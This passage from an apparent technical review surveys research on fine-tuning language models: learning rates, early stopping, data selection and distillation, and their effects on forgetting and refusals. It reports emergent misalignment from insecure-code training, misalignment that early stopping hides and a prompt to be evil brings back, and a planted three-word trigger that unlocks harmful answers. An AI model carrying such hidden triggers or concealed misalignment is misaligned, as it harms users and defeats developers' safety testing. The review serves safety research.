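Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether high learning rates cause forgetting only because they fit the new data more closely. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on a dataset of assistant conversations, at a range of constant learning rates, and scored them on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their internal representations had rotated further from the starting model's.

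In measurements along individual steps early in training, doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the rotation of the representations but less than doubled the reduction in loss. A run with large steps therefore rotates the representations further for the same reduction in loss.

How much a model forgets at a given fine-tuning rate also depends on the starting model. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose when developers lowered the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and sharper models forgot more at the same fine-tuning rate. In SmolLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped just as the pretraining rate began to fall. This evidence is correlational, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports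 the link with controlled pretraining runs, in which higher peak rates and shorter decay periods reduced later forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. So a fine-tuning rate that kept one model close to its starting point may not do the same for its successor.

### Similar gains with much less forgetting

Most comparisons of training methods choose settings by performance on the new task, which can hide large losses in older skills. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples, the model scored 67.35% on the new task, but its average on six older skills fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test,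 and averaged 9.27 points higher on the older skills.

They also reran four of the comparisons that Chen and colleagues used to argue for on-policy training. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the change in average score on five other tasks, both in percentage points. The aggressive settings follow the earlier study's released training script.

| Model and trained task | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
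|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

On the larger Llama, gentler supervised fine-tuning retained about as much as reinforcement learning. On the smaller one, reinforcement learning still retained more.

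The classical theory cannot explain these differences. Each pair of supervised runs made two passes over the same examples, so larger batches meant fewer steps. In the first row, the aggressive run took steps five times as large but only an eighth as many, so its ηt was about 63% of the gentler run's. Under the theory, a smaller ηt corresponds to a stronger penalty, yet the aggressive run's model lost 33 points. Joshi and colleagues also tracked training loss and weight drift in three norms, but neither differed noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

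In these experiments, the learning rate mattered much more than the stopping time. Fewer passes over the data would not have prevented the worst forgetting, because it began early in training. A third pass at a low learning rate improved the new skill slightly, but scores on it stayed below the best from higher rates.

### Is on-policy training still better?

These results weaken the case for on-policy training in *Retaining by Doing*, since much of the gap it reported came from the settings used for supervised fine-tuning. They bear less directly on *RL's Razor*, which had already compared dozens of settings per method. Joshi and colleagues also did not rerun its comparison with reinforcement learning.

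One comparison of supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy form of self-distillation chose settings for both by adding the gain on the new task to the change in nine older abilities. The two methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation was clearly better on bar-exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on the older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates. So on-policy training isn't necessary for retention, but it allows more error in the settings.

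The safety results are less reassuring than the averages. Joshi and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks with WildJailbreak and refusal of harmful prompts with WildGuardTest. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the Qwen2.5 models with the settings chosen for both gain and retention.

| Model and new task | Jailbreaks: before | SFT | Self-distillation | Refusals: before | SFT | Self-distillation |
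|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| 7B, tool use | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B, law | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| 14B, chemistry | 32.8 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| 14B, tool use | 32.8 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 14B, law | 32.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, the 14B model's average over all nine abilities fell by only 1.3 points, but its jailbreak score fell by 7.9. On chemistry and tool use, self-distillation, an on-policy method, lowered the jailbreak score more than supervised fine-tuning did at both model sizes. It lowered the score less only on law, where both methods roughly halved it.

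A developer who wants to keep refusals therefore has to measure them while choosing the settings. A few tests can be enough. Joshi and colleagues arrived at the same settings using only tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals as they did using all nine tests. Alternatively, the developer can add an explicit limit on how far the model changes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that a KL penalty on earlier data preserves the old predictions while the model learns the new data, and that mixing in pretraining text allows a high learning rate without much forgetting.

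### Stopping before emergent misalignment

Stopping time had a larger effect in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and trained a control on secure code, using rank-32 LoRA for the open models. To test for misalignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned when its average score was significantly below that of its secure-code control. This comparison separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

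GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original work on the phenomenon. Two of the open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein then searched the saved checkpoints from each of these seven open-model runs for the last one that did not differ significantly from the control.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
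| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, so most of the training that made them misaligned did little to improve their performance on it.

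But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it moved from 24 to 12 when only the seed changed. A developer who reused step 24 from the first run in the second would have released a misaligned model. Progress on the coding task did not predict misalignment, since its average correlation with the alignment score was only 0.07. Finding the last safe step required a test for misalignment and a control model to compare with. Even then, a step counted as safe if 720 completions showed no significant difference, so the test could miss a small amount of misalignment.

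OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides only the final GPT-4o model, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead of using an earlier checkpoint. The misalignment gap between the model and the control fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

Early stopping worked much less well when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe step between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe step. No model had come within 10% of its final training loss by that point. Bad medical advice is close to what the alignment test measures, so learning the task largely means failing the test.

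Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar link when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Misalignment generally increased as training loss fell, and no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. Rofin and colleagues, by contrast, found that learning rate mattered at equal loss, but they compared constant rates and measured general ability rather than misalignment.

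Even when early stopping succeeds, a system prompt may still bring out misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of the early-stopped models system prompts meant to elicit bad behavior. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave 43–48% misaligned completions, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the control. Under a prompt to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45%, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the control. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

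### Abrupt thresholds

A small increase in the learning rate can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. In the quadratic example, the threshold is 2/h, or 0.2 for a curvature of 10. Above it, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the error grows. In real networks, the threshold is hard to predict from curvature alone. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which training did not diverge at rates as high as 40/h, because the sharpness fell during training.

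A model's behavior can change abruptly even when the learning rate is too low to make training unstable. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a small model, SmolLM-360M, on ten sentences at five learning rates. A single boundary separated the combinations of sentence and learning rate in which the model's output drifted gradually from those in which it jumped. In one jump, the measured signal barely moved for nine steps while the gap between the underlying scores closed by about 0.01 per step. The weights were changing steadily, but the output did not show it until the gap had nearly closed.

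Misalignment can appear in a similar way. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Turner and colleagues that models with a rank-1 adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that, with harmless training data selected for its effect on safety, harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues used the same rate in their aggressive runs on Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Llama, but the onset of severe forgetting varied with the task and the method, so 5 × 10⁻⁵ is not a general boundary.

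Testing one run may not even show how a nearly identical run will turn out. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews from almost identical starting weights. At a learning rate close to the best one for the task, about 27% of predictions differed between runs, and making the initial difference ten billion times smaller did not reduce that share. A developer who repeats a run therefore has to test the new model, even if every setting is the same.

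## The choice of training examples

Two training runs with identical settings can end at very different distances from the starting model if they use different examples. An example that the starting model might well have generated barely changes the weights, while one it would almost never have generated can change them a great deal. Developers can therefore keep a model close to the starting model through their choice of examples alone.

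### The pull of a single token

A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token in the training text has probability p, its loss is −log p. The gradient of that loss is p − 1 for the token's own score and, for any other token's score, that other token's probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient from each score.

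| | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 0.105 | 4.61 |
| Gradient on the token's own score | −0.1 | −0.99 |
| Probability after one step | 0.917 | 0.068 |
| Reverse KL from the start (nats) | 0.0016 | 0.074 |

The unlikely token's gradient is 9.9 times as large, and its step moves the probabilities about 46 times as far in KL divergence.

When a model trains on fresh, unfiltered samples of its own output, the average gradient is zero, for the same reason that the K1 estimate has no average effect in the loss. The training moves the model in a consistent direction only if someone filters or edits the samples.

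When the model already finds every training example likely, the gradients are small, but AdamW scales them back up, so their small size protects the model less. The protection then comes mainly from gradients of different examples pointing in different directions and canceling out. Repeating a few fixed texts weakens this canceling, which may be why Chen and colleagues saw severe forgetting after two passes over a model's own correct answers.

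### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

Most demonstrations come from people or other models, so they contain phrasing that the model in training would rarely use. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the starting model rewrite the demonstrations before ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The model receives the instruction and the original response, labeled as a reference answer, and writes its own response. For math problems, a program compares the two final answers and keeps the original response if they differ.

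The test model was Llama-2-7b-chat. Before fine-tuning, it gave safe responses to 88.9% of harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix, and GPT-4 rated its answers better than those of an older OpenAI model in 66.0% of comparisons. The table gives both percentages after fine-tuning on the original responses and after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones.

| Training data | Safe under jailbreak: original | Rewritten | Answers preferred: original | Rewritten |
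|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.8 | 65.6 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 52.7 | 86.2 | 27.6 | 65.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 26.5 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 61.6 |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 58.1 | 78.1 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 61.5 | 87.5 | 65.3 | 72.9 |

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with the original solutions and to 34.4% with the rewritten ones. But rewriting recovered only 11 of the 34 points of jailbreak resistance lost in training on GSM8K, possibly because the dataset still contained the original solution wherever the model's answer differed. The safety scores also come from keyword matching, which is a crude way to recognize a refusal.

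Rewritten data is closer to the ideal labels that Shenfeld and colleagues calculated for their digit task. But rewriting changes only the wording and cannot make new facts likely under the model, which limited its value in Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests.

### Mixing in old data

A developer can also leave the new examples alone and add old ones. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added this term to the reinforcement-learning objective:

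γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text under the policy),

where γ sets its weight. They compared it with a stronger KL penalty on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD v2 and DROP, where reinforcement learning had lowered scores. At a suitable γ, scores on both tests recovered with little loss of reward. Raising the KL coefficient instead reduced the reward significantly, and the scores never fully recovered, even with GPT-3 as the reference. One likely reason is coverage. The KL penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, while pretraining text includes many passages like those in the tests. The finished models still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation.

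Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old data a model needs. If a fraction p of the training examples comes from pretraining data, the average loss is

(1 − p) · (loss on new data) + p · (loss on pretraining data),

so mixing is equivalent to adding the pretraining loss as a penalty. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from 12 domains. With p at just 1%, the models largely stopped forgetting, and their loss on new text from the target domain hardly changed. Such a small share is probably enough because the model soon memorizes a small fine-tuning set, whose gradient then shrinks, while the gradient from the old data grows as the model moves away from it.

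They fitted the rise in pretraining loss with

A · D^β / ( (1 + Bp) · N )^α + E,

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants for each domain. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Old data therefore reduces forgetting as if the model had 1 + Bp times as many parameters. By their fitted constants, mixing in 1% shrinks the first term by about 96% for mathematics problems, three quarters for scientific papers and half for English Wikipedia. Domains unlike the pretraining data caused the most forgetting and benefited most from mixing.

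These models had no safety training, and the experiment measured only how well they predicted pretraining text. That text contains few refusals of the kind developers train into assistants, so training on it may preserve a model's knowledge without preserving its refusals.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over the data and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

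| Model and data | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Mixing in refusal examples helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate was 21.8% with 250 of them added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original rate.

Later work found larger effects from less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

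Guo and colleagues emphasize that safety fell much further than general ability, but their training settings were aggressive. They made five passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate at which Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting in some runs, and Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With low-rank adapters, Llama's compliance rate was only 2.4% after training on 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. So the choice of examples and the training settings both affect how often the model still refuses.

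### Selecting examples by gradient size

If unlikely responses change the model most, leaving them out of the training data should protect refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by ranking the examples in the Dolly dataset by gradient size. It then fine-tuned models on different fifths of the data and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

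| Selected fifth | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Choosing examples near the median instead of at random avoided 65% of the increase in harmful compliance for Qwen and 74% for Llama. It also kept the models closer to their original aligned versions. Llama's KL divergence from its original was 0.06 with median examples, 0.11 with random ones and 0.14 with the examples that had the largest gradients.

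The large-gradient examples were harmless in content. Many were classification or reading questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with about 202 for the small-gradient examples. The large-gradient examples had an average loss of 5.23 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.5%. A chat model tends to answer classification and reading questions in full sentences, so it gives a one-word answer a very low probability. In this dataset, the mismatch in format was a greater threat to refusals than the content of the examples.

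Bach and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on four datasets in turn, selecting examples from each batch during training. Each cell of the next table gives the harmful compliance rate, then average task performance, both as percentages averaged over the stages of training.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Median gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7, 59.1 | 31.1, 58.9 | 10.2, 60.9 | 8.4, 60.1 |
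| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2, 46.5 | 31.9, 46.8 | 18.3, 46.4 | 13.3, 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6, 54.2 | 11.8, 55.0 | 6.0, 58.1 | 3.0, 56.3 |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safest for all three models, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with median-gradient examples. Compared with training on all the examples, selecting those with the smallest gradients lowered Llama's task performance and raised that of both Qwen models. Selecting median-gradient examples also made training take about 1.5 times as long. Even when trained on the smallest-gradient examples, Llama complied with 13.3% of harmful requests.

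Clipping large gradients, which shortens the step without removing the example, lowered Qwen2.5's compliance rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of training examples matters more than the size of their gradients. The test supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because AdamW largely undoes any uniform rescaling of gradients.

Guo and colleagues instead chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama that differed in their earlier safety training. Compliance rates were 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave 62–71%. Avoiding examples with gradients similar to those of harmful data reduced the damage on average, but most of it remained.

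Springer and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They argue that filtering examples by gradient protects the model only at the start of training, because later updates can move it in directions that affect refusals. Bach and colleagues' method partly addresses this by recomputing gradients as the model changes, but it measures only their size, not whether they point toward a loss of refusals.

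### What the data does not cover

Adding good examples to the training data keeps a model close to its reference only on prompts that resemble those examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned in every mixture containing up to 90% insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which made the context look like the code it was trained on.

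The cue can be a topic as well as a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on harmless chat after the insecure code didn't reliably remove the misalignment. Even after 10,000 such examples, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when prompts contained coding cues.

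An attacker can exploit this gap. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three made-up words, along with 100 ordinary safety examples. The fine-tuned model's harm rate was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% when the requests ended in the three words.

On prompts that the added data represents, a developer can measure how well the data keeps the model close to the starting model. If the starting model wrote the added responses, the developer can estimate the forward KL from that model by measuring how much the average loss rises on held-out responses of the same kind. The estimate applies only to that mix of prompts, and even there a small forward KL is a weak guarantee against rare harms. The rise in loss on pretraining text does not measure this KL, because the starting model did not write the text.

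Training on a later dataset can also undo the effect of an earlier one. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised compliance to 59.6%. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered it to 2.1%, so the model had not lost the ability to refuse. Training on ten safety examples brought it back to zero.

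## The teacher in distillation

The loss in distillation contains a KL divergence, but it measures the student's distance from the teacher, not from the model the student started as. For a prompt x, the loss is the average over responses y of

Σ D( student's next-token probabilities, teacher's next-token probabilities ).

The sum runs over the tokens of y. Both models condition on x and the earlier tokens of y, and D is either the forward or the reverse KL divergence.

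This loss is zero when the student and teacher agree, so on the training prompts a perfectly trained student is exactly as far from its starting model as the teacher is. In the earlier example of English and French replies, a student that started as the reference model and learned to match the evenly split model would have zero loss and be 1.61 nats from where it started.

If the teacher is the starting model itself, the same loss acts as a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether this could restore abilities lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, which lowered its average on six older tests from 65.5% to 53.4%. Distilling from the original model on general prompts then raised that average to 60.2% and left the chemistry score almost unchanged. GLM-5's final distillation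 stage uses a similar idea. In most distillation, however, the teacher can do something the student can't, so the loss moves the student away from its starting model.

### Three separate choices

Developers usually pair student-written responses with reverse KL and teacher-written responses with forward KL. This pairing comes from how KL over whole responses splits into per-token terms, but a program that compares the two models over the whole vocabulary at each position can use either direction with either source of text. Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training often also change the learning rate, which is a separate choice.

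In September 2026, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar varied all three independently in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, then distilled each into a 1-billion-parameter Llama student for 150 steps. They measured forgetting with seven tests on other tasks.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on the other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, regardless of whether the teacher or the student generated the responses and which direction of KL the loss used. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, forgetting rose steadily with the learning rate. At the same learning rate, the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every comparison, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument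 for on-policy training.

The direction of KL mattered more for learning the new task. Forward KL gave an average accuracy of 71–73% at both learning rates and with both sources of text, while reverse KL gave anything from 35% to 72%. The gradients suggest why. Write p for the student's probability of a token and q for the teacher's. The gradient on that token's score is

- p − q for forward KL,
- p · [ log(p/q) − reverse KL at that position ] for reverse KL.

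When the student gives French a 1% probability and the teacher gives it 50%, the gradient with respect to the logit for French is −0.49 under forward KL and about −0.046 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore pulls the student only weakly toward outputs it rarely produces. It can also produce very large gradients when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, which makes training unstable.

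The weak pull can help a student keep its earlier behavior. Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student later answered in Spanish. With student-written responses and reverse KL, the student mostly kept answering in English. The other three combinations of response source and KL direction transferred the Spanish almost completely. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that after some English text, the teacher still assigns high probability to an English continuation despite its instruction, so the student can match the teacher without switching languages.

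Student-written responses also raised accuracy by 10–15% on a harder version of the arithmetic task. So the source of the text affects what a student learns, though it had little effect on forgetting in these runs. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and mostly wrote short answers. In one test with longer mathematical solutions, student-written responses with reverse KL scored highest, but each setting had only one run.

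### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation keeps the teacher near the student by using the same model for both. In Shenfeld and colleagues' method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher receives the prompt and a demonstration of a good response, while the student receives only the prompt. The student generates a response, and training pulls its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. After training, the model should respond as if it had been given a demonstration.

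Shenfeld and colleagues justify this with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the current policy by exp(reward/β). They assume that a model shown a demonstration is close to that optimum. Solving for the reward, and leaving out constants, gives

log[ probability with the demonstration / probability without it ],

so imitating the teacher is equivalent to reinforcement learning on this implied reward.

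The assumption requires a teacher that succeeds at the task and stays near the current model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and all of them when shown the matching one. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The table gives percentage accuracy on each new task and average accuracy on the six older tests, which was 65.5% before training.

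| New task | SFT: new | SFT: older | SDFT: new | SDFT: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings by their performance on the new task. This puts supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, as Joshi and colleagues showed with better-tuned runs.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model learned less from self-distillation than from ordinary fine-tuning, but at 7 and 14 billion parameters, self-distillation beat fine-tuning by 4 and 7 points. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. This is to be expected when the teacher stays near the starting model, because such a teacher cannot demonstrate behavior that a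 single example fails to bring out.

### How the tie loosens

A teacher with frozen weights gives the student a fixed target, so a developer can measure before training how far the teacher is from the starting model and how often the teacher responds harmfully. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the student learned less from a frozen teacher, because the teacher didn't improve as the student did. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, because small random changes in the student fed back through its own targets.

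Their compromise is a slowly updated teacher. After each step,

teacher weights = α · (student weights) + (1 − α) · (old teacher weights),

with α between 0.01 and 0.05. The teacher starts as a copy of the original model, so after k steps the original weights make up a fraction (1 − α)^k of the average.

| α | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
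| 0.01 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |

Once that fraction is negligible, the teacher is a recent copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt. The loss then limits how far the student moves from its recent version, as a KL penalty does when developers keep resetting the reference model.

The drift could compound if each round's student becomes the next round's teacher. Suppose a demonstration triples the odds of a habit that starts at 1%. A student that matches a frozen teacher ends at 2.9%, about 0.01 nats from its start. If the teacher is replaced each round and the demonstration triples the odds every time, the habit reaches 71% after five rounds, 2.7 nats from the start. In practice the demonstration's effect probably shrinks as the student absorbs it, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

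*iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about small steps in general. Under Springer and colleagues' approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 steps of 0.0001 nats each in the same direction add up to about 1 nat.

Their method changes the target as well as the limit. At each token, the target is proportional to

(student probability)^(1−λ) · (teacher probability)^λ,

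where λ is just large enough for the target to carry a chosen amount of the teacher's information. This keeps each target near the current student. To limit the total change, they add μ times the forward KL from a frozen copy of the starting model, which is an explicit limit of the ordinary kind. Khamis and colleagues report that the full method learned new tasks better than plain SDFT in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the eighth. On the older tests, 73% of scores stayed within half a point of the starting model, compared with 52% for the best alternative. These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the anchor and how much from the gentler targets.

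### Drift across several tasks

*Denser ≠ Better*, from July 2026, examines a related method in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. The best update rate for the teacher varied by task. For mathematics, 1% gave the best results overall and 5% the worst, while for tool use a frozen teacher did best.

The researchers then separated the effect of how recent the teacher is from the effect of how often it changes by updating it only every ten steps. One 40% update moves the teacher about as far as ten 5% updates, but switching to the single larger update raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps scored slightly higher, at 72.9%. Keeping the teacher fixed between updates makes training more stable without tying the model to its start, because the first full replacement removes the original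 weights from the teacher. On graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, all of these versions scored below the original model.

Accuracy losses were larger when the model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With the teacher's update rate at zero, accuracy on mathematics rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but fell to 34% by the end. Tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% in the original model. At an update rate of 5%, the model collapsed after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a model trained with SDFT retained its skills across three tasks in a row, so the outcome depends on the method and the tasks.

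The weights and responses also drifted further than under GRPO. One reason follows from a theorem that extends the split in *RL's Razor* from policies that always succeed to policies with any success rate. The reverse KL of the teacher's target policy from the starting model equals the minimum for the target's success rate plus the target's KL from the policy that reaches that minimum. Suppose the starting model succeeds 25% of the time and the target 90%. The minimum is 0.95 nats. If the teacher always follows the method in the solution it saw, which the starting model uses in only a tenth of its correct answers, the total rises to 3.0 nats. A pass-or-fail reward scores all correct methods equally, so maximizing it doesn't require the extra 2.1 nats.

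The researchers partly undid the changes that training on mathematics had made to the model's weights. They kept only the 16 strongest components of each weight matrix's change and halved them. The score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, but accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%.

### Distilling a safety instruction

The extra text in the teacher's prompt can also be an instruction. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had read some text, such as a system prompt, without showing it that text again. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses student-written responses with reverse KL, and compares this with the older practice of using teacher-written responses with forward KL.

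One of the system prompts was for a safety task, classifying short texts from datasets on hate speech and tweets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. After distillation, with no prompt, it scored 77.2% with the older method and 79.6% with the new one. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher and then answered medical questions, retaining about 4 points more accuracy with the new method than with the older one. Because the two methods differ in both the source of text and the direction of KL, the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. The safety task measures whether a model recognizes hateful text, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

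Ye and colleagues also found that a frozen teacher worked much better than one that changes with the student. On a box-pushing puzzle, the model solved 9.4% of games before training, 18.8% after training with a changing teacher, and 53.9% after training with a frozen one.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals directly. The teacher reads a written safety policy, and the student learns from the teacher on harmful requests that another model writes to violate it. The method keeps the requests for which the student gives the teacher's response the lowest probability relative to the student's own response. This is the opposite of selecting examples with moderate gradients to protect refusals, because the aim here is to change how the model responds to harmful requests. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

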